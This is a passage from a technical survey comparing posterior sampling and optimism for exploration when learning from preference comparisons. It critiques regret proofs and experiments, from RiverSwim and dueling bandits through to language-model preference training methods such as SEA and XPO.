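The value of δ₂ doesn't depend on which states the dataset covers. If all 1,000 offline pairs in RiverSwim stay near the left bank and γ is 0.01, the formula puts simple regret below 10⁻⁴⁸ after one online round, even though the learner has no data about the far reward. The error comes from counting winning trajectories through a state as if every offline pair passed through that state at the same step. Agnihotri and colleagues write that low coverage worsens the bound through the visit counts, but the formula doesn't contain these counts.

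The proof's treatment of raters has similar problems. The proof counts an error only when raters choose the trajectory that scores lower by their own values, so a careful rater with mistaken values has an error rate near zero.

A sign error in the derivation also makes the formula for γ decrease as the rater's knowledge λ decreases. With the correct sign, γ can be small only if every offline pair differs in true reward by more than B√(2 log(2√d N))/λ, where B is an upper bound on the size of the trajectory features. For 1,000 pairs in 20-step RiverSwim and λ = 50, this threshold is about 1.7.

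The online part of the proof bounds the error in the sampled transitions but omits the error in the sampled rewards, which the learner has to correct using the labels. In a problem with one state, for example, the learner has nothing to learn about transitions but still has to find the best action from labels.

The proof also includes the claim that each action in each state gets more than 4H expected visits per episode, which is impossible because an episode has only H steps. The rate in K depends on this claim. PSPL may still work well in practice, but the published proof supports neither that rate nor the exponential benefit of offline data.

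### Feel-Good sampling for single choices

Posterior sampling can match the best worst-case rate when each episode is a single choice. In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Li, Zhao and Gu (2024) adapt Zhang's tilt towards promising models for use with comparisons. In each round, the learner sees a context, such as a prompt, and chooses two options whose rewards are linear in d features.

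It draws θ¹ and θ² independently and picks the best option for each. The distribution of θʲ, for j = 1 or 2, is proportional to the prior multiplied by the exponential of

$$\sum_{i<t}\left[-\eta\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\,\theta\cdot(\phi_i^1-\phi_i^2)}\right)+\mu\max_a\theta\cdot\left(\phi_i(a)-\phi_i^{3-j}\right)\right],$$

where y_i is 1 if the first option won round i and −1 if it lost. The logarithmic term favours coefficients that explain the labels. The term with μ favours coefficients under which some option would have been much better than the opponent's choice in that round. If the best option was worth 5 under θ and the opponent's was worth 3, θ gains 2μ. With μ = 0 and η = 1, this is ordinary posterior sampling.

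Because labels depend on differences, Li and colleagues subtract the opponent's value, whereas Zhang does not. This subtraction and the independence of the two choices remove a cross term from the proof.

The resulting worst-case regret is of order d√T, which matches a lower bound Saha proved in 2021 and avoids the extra √d. This rate omits any dependence on κ because the range of rewards is treated as a constant.

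Some optimistic algorithms have the same rate, and one of them has regret of order √(dT log K) with K options, which is about a quarter of d√T for 100 features and 1,000 options. Sampling extends more easily to infinitely many options, since the learner only has to find the best option for each draw. Zhang regards the tilt as a form of optimism, so the result for tilted sampling doesn't show that plain posterior sampling would do as well.

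### Choosing the second trajectory

The choice of the second policy matters most after the posterior has narrowed. For example, the posterior might give one policy a 99% chance of being the best, divide the remaining 1% among many others, and barely change from one round to the next.

| Source of the second policy | Chance that the two policies differ | Continuing loss from the second policy |
|---|---|---|
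| Another independent draw | 2% | Almost none |
| The previous round's policy | 2% | Almost none |
| The best policy for the latest estimate | 1% | None, if the estimate is right |
| A fixed reference policy | 99% or more | The reference's shortfall, every round |
| Redrawing until the policy differs | 100% | The alternative's shortfall, every round |

Pairing a new draw with the previous policy is as likely to give two different policies as drawing both independently, because the previous policy is itself a recent draw. Reusing the previous policy halves the planning and simplifies the proof, but it doesn't prevent comparisons from becoming repetitive. When the two policies are the same and transitions are deterministic, the label is a coin flip. If transitions are random, the two trajectories can still differ, and the label then reveals something about the rewards.

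This loss of information is acceptable when the goal is low cumulative regret, because a learner that has found the best policy should keep using it. The loss becomes harmful if an approximate posterior assigns the best policy zero probability, because neither method will ever test that policy.

The batched version of RPO uses the best policy for the latest estimate as one of its two policies throughout a batch. Only the other policy, which is sampled, explores. The two policies therefore differ about half as often as they would with independent draws, and the loss from exploration is also about half as large.

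Wang, Liu and Jin's reduction uses a fixed reference, so labels stay informative about the gap between the reference and each new policy. But comparing two good policies through the reference takes more labels than comparing them directly. For the same precision, it takes four times as many if all three are about equally good, about 10 times as many if the reference is worse by 2, and about 150 times as many if it is worse by 5. The number grows because the labels increasingly favor the good policies over the reference.

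Redrawing until the policies differ also keeps the labels informative and concentrates them on policies that might be the best. In this example it takes about 100 draws per round on average, and each draw requires solving a planning problem. Regret also keeps growing, because the learner runs an alternative in every round even after it has found the best policy.

### Which claims of superiority are theorems

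The table compares the main results, leaving out logarithms. T counts rounds, except for Dueling Posterior Sampling, where it counts steps.

| Method | Setting | Kind of regret | Bound | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism, Pacchiano and colleagues | Trajectories, known transitions | Worst case | κd√T | No efficient method known |
| Optimism, Chen, Zhong and colleagues | Trajectories, linear link | Worst case | d√(HT) | No efficient method known |
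| Optimism, Ben Yahmed and colleagues | Single choices | Worst case | d√T + κd³ | Easy for a short list of options |
| Dueling Posterior Sampling, Novoseller and colleagues | Tabular, linear link | Bayesian, asymptotic | S√(2AT log A) | Ordinary planning |
| PR-LSVI, Wu and Sun | Linear decision processes | Worst case | d³H^(5/2)√(κT) + later terms | Polynomial time |
| PbTS, Wu and Sun | General models | Bayesian | κd^(3/2)√T for linear rewards, plus a transition term | Ordinary planning, if the posterior is available |
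| RPO, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Any process with a suitable planner | Worst case, excluding practice | √(κd³T) | Polynomial time with that planner |
| Value sampling, Feng and Fu | Known transitions | Bayesian | κH√(dT log N), proof incomplete | Posterior is hard to compute |
| PSPL, Agnihotri and colleagues | Tabular, offline data | Bayesian, simple | √(S²AH³/K), proof incomplete | Ordinary planning, approximate posterior |
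| Feel-Good sampling, Li and colleagues | Single choices | Worst case | d√T | Approximate sampling |

The strongest theoretical argument for sampling is computational. Wu and Sun prove that a randomised learner can have worst-case regret of order √T and run in polynomial time. No optimistic algorithm in the table has both properties for trajectory comparisons. One may still exist, since the known hardness results cover only particular search problems.

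None of these theorems shows that sampling needs fewer comparisons than optimism. For d = 12 and κ = 150, the factor multiplying √T is about 510 for RPO and 1,800 for the optimistic algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues. RPO's factor is smaller because its confidence ellipsoid is smaller. If an optimistic learner used the same ellipsoid, its bound would be of order √κ·d√T and the factor would be about 150. With a correct prior, posterior sampling matches that rate on average in the linear case.

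In this setting, the claim that posterior sampling learns faster is therefore empirical. Li and colleagues motivate their method with experiments by Osband and Van Roy, among others, that used numerical rewards. Agnihotri and colleagues also cite work with numerical rewards when they say posterior sampling performs better in practice.

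## Experiments with comparison feedback in simulated tasks

There is little direct evidence that posterior sampling learns faster from comparisons than optimism does. Of three simulation studies with trajectory comparisons, only one included an optimistic algorithm, and that algorithm started with less data than the others. Simulations with single choices include a larger number of optimistic algorithms, but these differ from the sampling methods in other ways besides how they explore.

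### Dueling Posterior Sampling and random exploration

Novoseller and colleagues tested Dueling Posterior Sampling on RiverSwim with 50-step episodes, a set of randomly generated decision processes with 10 states and 5 actions, and Mountain Car. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. They divided the car's position and velocity into 10 intervals each and gave a reward of −1 per step, for up to 500 steps.

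A program generated the labels by comparing the trajectories' total rewards, which the learner never saw. Each problem had five noise levels, four with a logistic link and one with a linear link, and each algorithm ran 100 times. The linear link was the noisiest. Under it, a trajectory was certain to win only if its reward lead was the largest possible, and a lead a tenth of that size gave it a 55% chance.

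The baseline was EPMC (Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo), which explores by taking a uniformly random action with some probability. Novoseller and colleagues also gave ordinary posterior sampling the true reward at every step, as an upper limit on what a learner could achieve from comparisons. Dueling Posterior Sampling did much better than EPMC and came close to this limit with all three of its methods for assigning credit. The versions with Gaussian processes, which the regret theorem doesn't cover, were often the best.

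Tuning doesn't explain Dueling Posterior Sampling's advantage over EPMC. Novoseller and colleagues tried 81 settings of EPMC, with 100 runs of each, and picked the best for each problem and noise level. They tuned Dueling Posterior Sampling only at the lowest noise level, with 30 runs per setting.

But EPMC is a weak baseline in these problems. Occasional random actions almost never take the swimmer to the far end of RiverSwim. EPMC also assumes that both trajectories start in the same state, while each Mountain Car episode starts in a random one. The experiment therefore shows that posterior sampling can beat random exploration, but it provides no evidence about optimism.

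### Why some noise helped in RiverSwim

Most versions of Dueling Posterior Sampling did best in RiverSwim at a temperature of 1, even though the preference labels were far more accurate at 0.001. Novoseller and colleagues explain that nearly noiseless preferences make it harder for the learner to escape the local optimum at the left bank.

The table shows how this can happen. It gives the calculated chance that the better trajectory wins when the reward is 0.005 at the left bank and 1 at the far end.

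| Temperature | One extra left stroke at the bank | 50 left strokes against no reward | Ten far rewards against 50 left strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50.1% | 56% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 53% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 51% | 73% |

At a temperature of 0.001, the judge prefers one extra left stroke almost as reliably as it prefers ten far rewards. The regression gives every win the same score of 1/2, so a few early comparisons near the bank can make swimming left look very valuable. At a temperature of 1, the same comparisons are almost random, so the estimated reward for swimming left stays small and a sampled reward for the unexplored states upstream is more likely to exceed it. At a temperature of 10, even the far reward produces unreliable labels.

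The noise level therefore matters in any comparison between exploration methods. A test at one temperature could favour a method mainly because its reward model suits labels with that much noise.

### Posterior sampling with a head start

Agnihotri and colleagues compared PSPL with Dueling Posterior Sampling and with the optimistic algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, which they call LPbRL. They ran each algorithm five times on RiverSwim and Mountain Car, and report that PSPL outperformed the other two.

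The algorithms didn't start with the same information. PSPL began with 1,000 labelled pairs, so it had data from 2,000 trajectories before its first online round. Dueling Posterior Sampling also used offline pairs, to initialise its transition and reward models. LPbRL started without any because, according to Agnihotri and colleagues, it doesn't specify how to use offline data.

PSPL's regret fell substantially when it had more offline pairs, or pairs from a more competent rater. Some of its advantage over LPbRL must therefore come from the offline data, and the experiment can't show how much would remain without it.

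The researchers could have made the comparison fairer by adding the offline pairs to LPbRL's data or by starting all three algorithms without data. The first option would have required modest changes to the algorithm, because LPbRL estimates rewards from labelled pairs by maximum likelihood.

PSPL also had the advantage of being given the rater's deliberateness β and knowledge λ. In the main comparison, β was 10 and λ was 50, so with this λ each of the rater's reward coefficients was typically off by only 0.02.

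LPbRL also requires a search over time-dependent policies, which is infeasible to do exactly even in 20-step RiverSwim. The description of the experiments omits how the researchers carried out this search. If they used an approximation, LPbRL's higher regret could be due to a poor search as well as a poor exploration rule.

The comparison with Dueling Posterior Sampling is fairer, since both algorithms used offline data. But both choose their two policies by independent draws, so PSPL's better results are more likely to come from its model of the rater or its way of approximating the posterior. The results are therefore weak evidence about how to explore.

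### Wrong assumptions about the rater

PSPL requires values for β and λ, which a designer would rarely know. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest estimating β by maximum likelihood or from how evenly the actions in the offline data are distributed. They consider λ practically impossible to estimate from one rater, because one rater provides only a single draw of the mistaken coefficients.

They therefore tested PSPL with wrong assumptions. In one test, the rater always chose the trajectory that scored higher by their own values, but PSPL was set up for a rater who makes occasional random errors. In others, the true λ was 1,000 or the true β was 10, but PSPL used a different value. PSPL performed worse as the mismatch grew but still beat the baselines.

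These tests make it less likely that PSPL's advantage depends on knowing the rater's exact parameters. However, PSPL still has a head start over LPbRL, and the tests still rely on the Bradley–Terry model's assumption of a consistent score.

### Image generation

Agnihotri and colleagues also applied PSPL and Dueling Posterior Sampling to image generation, using Pick-a-Pic, a dataset with more than 500,000 human choices between two images made from the same prompt. They treated the 50 steps that turn random noise into an image as a trajectory. Both algorithms had access to 50,000 offline preferences and then trained for 100,000 online episodes on each group of similar prompts.

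PSPL's final images had higher average rewards over five runs. Training took about the same time, 3.7 hours for PSPL and 3.5 for Dueling Posterior Sampling. Agnihotri and colleagues left out LPbRL because its search grows exponentially with the number of states and actions, so this experiment again doesn't compare sampling with optimism.

People supplied the offline preferences, and a program generated the online ones by always choosing the image with the higher score. The score was a weighted average of two automatic measures, one trained on human preferences and one that rates aesthetic quality. The researchers used the same score to evaluate the final images, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer them.

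The reward model was also very simple, with three features: how well the final image matches the prompt, the size of the predicted noise, and the position of the step in the sequence. The last feature adds up to the same total in every 50-step trajectory, so it cancels in every comparison, and the model could predict preferences only from the match with the prompt and the amount of noise.

### Cartpole with at most 150 labels

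Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their randomised method, RPO, on Cartpole, where the learner moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. They generated the preferences from the task's built-in reward and ran each algorithm ten times. In each of 30 rounds, the learner collected five pairs of trajectories, so it could request at most 150 labels in total.

The experiments compared three versions of RPO. One asked for labels in every round, one asked in batches, and one also used optimal design to choose the most informative pairs from each batch. All three performed about as well as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, that was trained on the true reward. The version with optimal design reached the highest performance with far fewer labels than the other two.

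RPO needed far fewer labels than the PPO baseline, which used 4,915,200 observations of the reward. But RPO ran 30 PPO updates in each round, or 900 in total, compared with the 50 implied by the baseline's observation count. If each update used the same number of simulated steps, RPO took about 88 million steps, 18 times as many as the baseline. The simulation took less than three minutes on one computer, but that many steps would be impractical on a physical robot.

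This experiment also lacked an optimistic learner for comparison, and it had no greedy learner that planned for the estimated reward without adding noise, so it can't show whether randomised exploration was necessary. The reduction in labels came from choosing among recorded pairs, which an optimistic learner could also do.

The amount of exploration also differed from the theory. The width of the noise in round t was 0.01 + max(1, log t), which is about 3.4 by round 30. This formula omits κ and the number of features, both of which the proof requires. The regret theorem therefore doesn't cover the version that performed well.

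### Comparisons with optimism in dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit, the learner repeatedly picks two options from a fixed list and observes which one wins. There are no states or transitions, so optimistic algorithms are easy to run.

*Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) introduced RUCB, which uses optimistic estimates of the win rates to pick a possible champion, then applies ordinary UCB to pick a challenger.

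Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, compared Double Thompson Sampling with RUCB and several other algorithms. Their algorithm keeps a separate posterior for each pair's win rate. It draws a rate for every pair and picks the option that beats the most others. It then draws new rates against that option and picks the strongest challenger, which can be the first option itself if every drawn rate is below 1/2.

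The algorithm combines posterior sampling with confidence bounds that exclude unlikely winners. Wu and Liu use an example to explain why the bounds are needed. Option 1 beats every other option 50.1% of the time, while option 2 always beats everything except option 1. With ten options, option 2 is certain of eight wins in every draw. Until the learner has enough data to recognise option 1's tiny advantages, each of option 1's simulated comparisons is close to a coin flip. It must win nearly all of them to be picked first, which happens in only about 1% of rounds. Confidence bounds eventually exclude option 2. In the experiments, such exclusions were rare, so most choices came from sampling.

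Wu and Liu used win rates between five ranking methods for search results and averaged their results over 500 runs. In the first problem, where one method beat all the others, Double Thompson Sampling had much lower regret than RUCB and the other existing algorithms. In the second, three methods tied for the most pairwise wins. A version of Double Thompson Sampling with better tie-breaking had less than 10% of the regret of CCB, an optimistic algorithm designed for such cases.

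The optimistic algorithms had tight confidence bounds. Wu and Liu set the constant in these bounds to 0.51, just above the 0.5 that their theorem requires, and used the same value in Double Thompson Sampling. If an option wins 45% of its comparisons with the champion, RUCB with this constant needs about 2,800 comparisons to rule it out over a million rounds, close to the asymptotic lower bound of about 2,760. The difference in regret may therefore come from which pairs the algorithms compare, whereas UCRL2's slow learning with numerical rewards came partly from loose confidence sets.

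*Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (2017) gives some independent support. It mainly tested a different algorithm, but Double Thompson Sampling performed best among the standard dueling bandit methods it compared. The tuning was uneven, though, because the researchers optimised the learning rate of Double Thompson Sampling on separate data but kept RUCB at a fixed setting of 0.51.

### Results with contextual choices

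When options have features, the learner can also use a comparison to learn about options it has never tried. Li and colleagues compared their Feel-Good Thompson sampling with MaxInP, MaxPairUCB, CoLSTIM and VACDB on synthetic problems of this kind, and report that it outperformed them by a large margin.

This result is hard to attribute to sampling alone, because Zhang regards the Feel-Good term as a form of optimism. One of the competing algorithms, CoLSTIM, also adds random perturbations to its estimated rewards. The experiment therefore compares different mixtures of randomness and optimism.

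Some of the evidence favours optimism. In simulations by Ben Yahmed and colleagues, their optimistic algorithm beat a method based on posterior sampling, but these simulations don't isolate the effect of the exploration rule either.

### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test should begin with a problem where exact optimism is possible. In RiverSwim, for example, researchers could limit every algorithm to policies that depend only on the swimmer's position. There are 64 such policies and 2,016 pairs of different policies, few enough for a computer to check them all. The policy of always swimming right is still among them, and the learner still has to discover it.

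Both algorithms should start with the same data and information about the rater, and use the same model to measure uncertainty. In each round, researchers could draw 1,000 models from one posterior and calculate the value of all 64 policies under each. The sampling learner would pick one of these models at random and follow the best policy under it. The optimistic learner would score each policy by a high quantile of its 1,000 values and follow the policy with the highest score.

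The methods also have to choose the second policy by the same rule, such as reusing the previous round's choice. Otherwise, one method might do better only because its comparisons are more informative. Comparing them with a greedy learner that uses the same posterior would show whether the problem requires exploration.

Each method should get the same amount of tuning on separate problems, since tuning alone reversed the ranking of UCB and posterior sampling on the simulated recommendation website. Varying the posterior width for the sampling learner and the quantile for the optimistic one would show whether a result depends on a lucky setting. The test should also cover several noise levels, given the RiverSwim results.

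Computing time needs a separate comparison. With equal numbers of labels and exact planning, the test measures how well each rule learns from people's answers. If the methods instead get equal computing time on a large problem, an optimistic learner may have to stop its search early, and sampling could win because its planning is easier. That would be a practical advantage, but it wouldn't show that sampling needs fewer labels. Experiments should also count practice in a simulator among the resources each method uses.

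Experiments need more runs when regret varies more from run to run. In Wu and Liu's problem with several winners, the standard deviation of regret was almost 200% of the mean for ECW-RMED, an algorithm designed to match the theoretical lower bound, and 13% for their improved version of Double Thompson Sampling. With five runs, the standard error of the average would be about 89% and 6% of the mean, respectively. With 500 runs, it would be about 9% and 0.6%.

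## Exploration in preference training of language models

Preference training of a language model is easier than the general problem in several respects. A trajectory is usually one response to a prompt, and the transitions are known because each step appends a token to the text. For a given prompt, the learner therefore faces a single choice among a very large number of responses, as in a contextual dueling bandit.

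Sampling repeatedly from the starting model also provides some exploration, because the model already writes sensible text and its responses vary. If 1% of its responses contain a useful idea, 100 samples include at least one such response 63% of the time. If only one in a million does, the chance is about 0.01%, and the learner needs another way to find the idea.

Planning also changes, because the learner can't search all possible texts and often picks from a few sampled candidates instead. Sixteen candidates make only 120 pairs, few enough to score them all under any exploration rule, so optimism is no longer hard to compute.

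Most methods also penalise the learner for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the starting model. The objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[ r(\tau) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} \right],$$

where π(τ) is the probability that the policy produces response τ and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective raises the probability of good responses by a factor that depends on their reward:

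$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one response is better than another by 1, the ratio of their probabilities shifts by a factor of 2.7 when β = 1 and by a factor of 22,000 when β = 0.1.

### Epistemic neural networks

Posterior sampling requires a reward model that represents uncertainty. An ordinary reward model gives a single score r(x, y) to response y to prompt x. An epistemic neural network takes a third input z, the epistemic index, and gives a score r(x, y | z). Each value of z yields a different plausible reward function, so drawing one z at random and using it to score all the candidate responses approximates sampling a reward function from the posterior.

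The simplest version is an ensemble, in which z is the index of the model to use. The models usually share one large network and differ only in a small final part, called a head, so ten of them require little more compute than one.

The index z distinguishes between two situations in which an ordinary reward model makes the same prediction. Suppose the predicted chance that response A beats response B is 50%. If raters are evenly divided, every value of z gives 50%, and another label provides almost no information. If the learner is instead uncertain which response is better, half the values of z might give 90% and the other half 10%. The learner should then predict that two labels for this pair will agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% when raters are divided.

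*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used joint predictions of this kind to test an ensemble of ten heads on top of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. The ensemble predicted single labels about as well as an ordinary reward model did, but was much better at predicting labels jointly.

An ensemble is still a rough substitute for a posterior. With ten heads, the estimated chance that a response is the best can only be a multiple of 10%, so it can't be 1%. Feng and Fu's regret bound, by contrast, assumes exact posterior draws.

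### Query rules with a fixed language model

*Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) proposed a simple form of Thompson sampling, which draws one model from an ensemble for each prompt and uses it to write both responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead kept the language model fixed and sampled reward functions. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote candidate responses, up to 100 of them, and one of four rules chose the two to compare:

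- Passive exploration takes two random responses.
- Boltzmann exploration uses an ordinary reward model and favours candidates with high scores.
- Infomax picks the pair whose win probability varies most across the ensemble.
- Double Thompson sampling draws an index and picks the best candidate for it, then draws again until it gets a different candidate. After 30 failed attempts, it picks the second response at random.

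A larger model, fitted to human preference data, simulated the rater. Two labels for the same pair agreed 62% of the time on average, which is the rate expected if the rater picks the better response about 74% of the time. That 74% corresponds to a reward gap of about 1, so a typical comparison was much less lopsided than those that make κ large.

Gemini Nano generated 100 responses to each test prompt, and the one with the highest estimated reward was compared with an ordinary response. The measure of progress was the win rate, or how often the simulated rater would prefer the selected response. Double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rate, averaged over five runs. With about a tenth as many labels, it matched the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000.

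One prompt shows how estimating uncertainty helped. The simulated rater preferred response A to response B 57.5% of the time, but Boltzmann exploration and double Thompson sampling both favoured B at some point in training. The ensemble's range of predictions still included the possibility that A was better, and double Thompson sampling eventually corrected its mistake. Boltzmann exploration had no uncertainty estimate and continued to favour B.

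Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it uses labels to reduce uncertainty that doesn't matter, such as uncertainty about the exact quality of a response already known to be poor. The language model never changed, so it kept producing such responses. The experiment is good evidence for double Thompson sampling over the other three rules, but it didn't include an optimistic rule.

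### SEA

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains the language model along with the reward ensemble, so the candidates improve over time. Its method, SEA, uses Thompson sampling to pick the first response from the current model's candidates. When the feedback comes from users of a live product, SEA picks the second response by redrawing the reward function until it gets a different response, which keeps both responses good. When the feedback comes from paid annotators, SEA instead picks the candidate whose chance of beating the first response varies most across the ensemble.

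Liu and colleagues compared these rules with one that chooses the most uncertain pair. Double Thompson sampling gave the best responses during training, which is what cumulative regret measures, and choosing the most uncertain pair gave the worst. The ranking changed when they evaluated the trained model, as simple regret does. The model learned fastest with the rule for paid annotators, followed by the most uncertain pairs, and slowest with double Thompson sampling. Users are happier when both responses are good, but the model often learns less from comparing them.

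In the main experiments, SEA trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts, using a separate reward model as the rater. It beat online training without deliberate exploration at all three sizes and with all three training losses that Liu and colleagues tried. Overall, they report that SEA needed a fifth to a half as many labels.

Exploration accounts for only part of SEA's gain. SEA also trains the language model on extra labels that come from randomly chosen members of its own ensemble and require no human effort. In tests with the smallest model, active exploration helped even without these labels, and adding them helped further.

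### Efficient Exploration at Scale

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained Gemma, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, on up to 200,000 prompts about subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their algorithm matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000.

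They compared four algorithms, which differ in how often they update the language model and in which pairs they ask about.

| Algorithm | Updates to the language model | Pair it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After collecting all the choices | Two samples from the starting model |
| Periodic | Retrained after every 25,600 choices | Two samples from the latest retrained model |
| Online | After every 64 choices | Two random responses out of 16 |
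| Information-directed | After every 64 choices | The most informative pair out of 16 |

The information-directed algorithm adds an ensemble of 100 heads to the reward model, which increases its size by less than 5%. For each of the 120 possible pairs, it calculates the win probability under every head, then picks the pair whose probabilities have the largest variance.

For example, one prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The pair with the smallest variance was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing. The pair with the largest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", which are different answers, so a choice between them would be informative.

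The rule also avoids lopsided comparisons. If half the heads estimate a reward gap of 5 and the other half a gap of 8, the win probabilities are 99.3% and 99.97%, so their standard deviation is only 0.3 percentage points. If the estimates are −1 and 1, the standard deviation is 23 points. Wu and Sun's query rule, which uses the gap itself, would favour the first pair.

The algorithm never picks a response for being the best under a sampled reward function, so it isn't posterior sampling. It also doesn't weigh information against expected regret, as the information-directed sampling defined earlier does. It resembles infomax, which did worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. The algorithm may have succeeded here because the language model keeps improving, so fewer of the 16 candidates are poor responses that aren't worth asking about. Asghari and colleagues didn't compare it with double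 Thompson sampling, so their result doesn't show which rule is better.

### Separating exploration from online training

The tenfold gain compares the complete algorithm with offline training, so it reflects both frequent updates and exploration. The best measure of exploration's effect is the comparison between the online and information-directed algorithms. Both update the model after every 64 choices and generate 16 candidates per prompt, but only the information-directed one uses an exploration rule to choose which pair to compare, and it performed clearly better. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and exploration each bring large gains.

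The larger reward model probably doesn't explain that advantage. The information-directed algorithm has a more complex head for its main reward estimate, but giving the other algorithms such a head didn't improve them. The choice of pair, however, may help in two ways, because the algorithm trains both the reward model and the language model on that pair.

Online training itself depends on a change that Asghari and colleagues call the affirmative nudge. For each pair of responses, the algorithm changes the probability of response Y in proportion to

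$$p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon,$$

where p is the estimated chance that Y beats Y′ and ε is a small positive number. It then does the same for Y′. If p = 0.7, the signals without the nudge are 0.2 for Y and −0.2 for Y′. With ε = 0.01 they become 0.21 and −0.19, so the algorithm encourages the better response slightly more than it discourages the worse one.

Without the nudge, the win rate rose and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results. Online training also needed a separate reward model. Without one, the best version that Asghari and colleagues found improved on offline training but was not competitive with their online algorithm. These two tests help explain why online training worked, but they don't measure the value of choosing informative pairs.

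Asghari and colleagues project that the gain will grow to a factor of 1,000, with one million choices matching a billion offline ones. They fitted each algorithm's win rate after n choices with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

where a and b are constants. On this curve, every tenfold increase in choices cuts the remaining losses by the same proportion. The offline data end at about 200,000 choices, so the projection extends that curve to 5,000 times as many.

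The thousandfold gain, unlike the measured tenfold gain, is a forecast, and small changes in the curves would alter it a great deal. Matching 200,000 offline choices with 20,000, and a billion with a million, implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the exploring algorithm as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million choices would be about 230-fold. The forecast also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, but those in the 2024 experiments appeared to level off.

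The same simulator supplied the labels and measured the win rates, so the experiment shows that the algorithm learns the simulator's preferences quickly. That result may not carry over fully to people whose choices are less consistent.

### Optimism as an extra term in the loss

Other researchers have made optimism practical for language models by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Taking logarithms in the formula for the best penalised policy gives

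$$r(\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} + V, \qquad V = \beta \log Z,$$

where V is the highest achievable value of the penalised objective for this prompt. In a comparison between two responses to the same prompt, V cancels. The policy's probabilities therefore determine the predicted win rate, and DPO adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the labels.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, add one term to this loss. In each round of their algorithm, XPO, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other. XPO then chooses the policy that minimises

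$$\alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi(\tilde\tau_i) + \text{DPO loss},$$

where τ̃ᵢ is the reference policy's response in round i and α sets the amount of optimism. The new term lowers the probability of the reference responses, which pushes the policy towards less familiar ones.

It isn't obvious that this is a form of optimism. Comparisons can't reveal the overall level of rewards, so the learner can set the average reward of the reference policy's responses to zero. Averaging the formula for r(τ) over these responses then gives

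$$V = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\tau \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(\tilde\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde\tau)}\right].$$

A policy that gives the reference responses lower probability corresponds to a reward model with a higher best value, and the extra term favours such models.

For example, suppose the reference policy writes response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time, and β = 1. Two reward models fit the data equally well. In the first, the responses are equally good, and the corresponding policy writes B 10% of the time. In the second, B is better by 2, and the policy writes B 45% of the time. The average log probability of the reference responses is −0.33 under the first policy and −0.62 under the second. XPO picks the second policy because its average is lower, and the responses it collects soon show whether B is better.

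This avoids the search over a confidence set, because each policy represents the reward model for which it is optimal, and its log probabilities give the value. The DPO loss replaces the confidence set by penalising models that fit the data badly. Training can then be a single run of ordinary gradient steps.

Optimisation can still be hard, because the extra term makes the loss non-convex even for simple policies. Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder as β falls, and the objective can approach the standard, intractable form of optimism. Their guarantee applies to the policy with the lowest loss, which gradient steps may not find.

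If they do find it, the gap between the best of XPO's policies and the optimum shrinks as 1/√T, even if the reference policy rarely produces good responses. The bound contains a factor of e^(2R_max), where R_max is the range of rewards. This factor is about 22,000 when R_max = 5. SE-POPO, a 2025 method, removed the exponential dependence on R_max.

Two similar methods appeared at almost the same time. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPO, which fits a reward model while adding or subtracting the highest value achievable under that model. VPO adds the value to be optimistic in online learning and subtracts it to be cautious with offline data. SELM, short for self-exploring language models, also adds an exploration term to DPO. Xie and colleagues note that SELM has no guarantee on how many labels it needs, while VPO's guarantee covers only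 linear rewards and depends exponentially on the penalty. They also report that exploration helped in both papers' experiments.

XPO's own experiments give weak evidence that its extra term helps. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three rounds, with another model supplying the preferences. XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the extra term. They caution that scores on these benchmarks can vary by 3 to 4 points between training runs, which is more than either difference. After the first round, XPO scored slightly lower than the procedure without the term on both benchmarks.

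Asghari and colleagues tried methods that train the policy directly and found that these couldn't compete with online training that used a reward model. Their result is also relevant to XPO, VPO and SELM, which all train the policy directly, but they don't say whether they tried XPO.

### Whether the learner needs to explore deliberately

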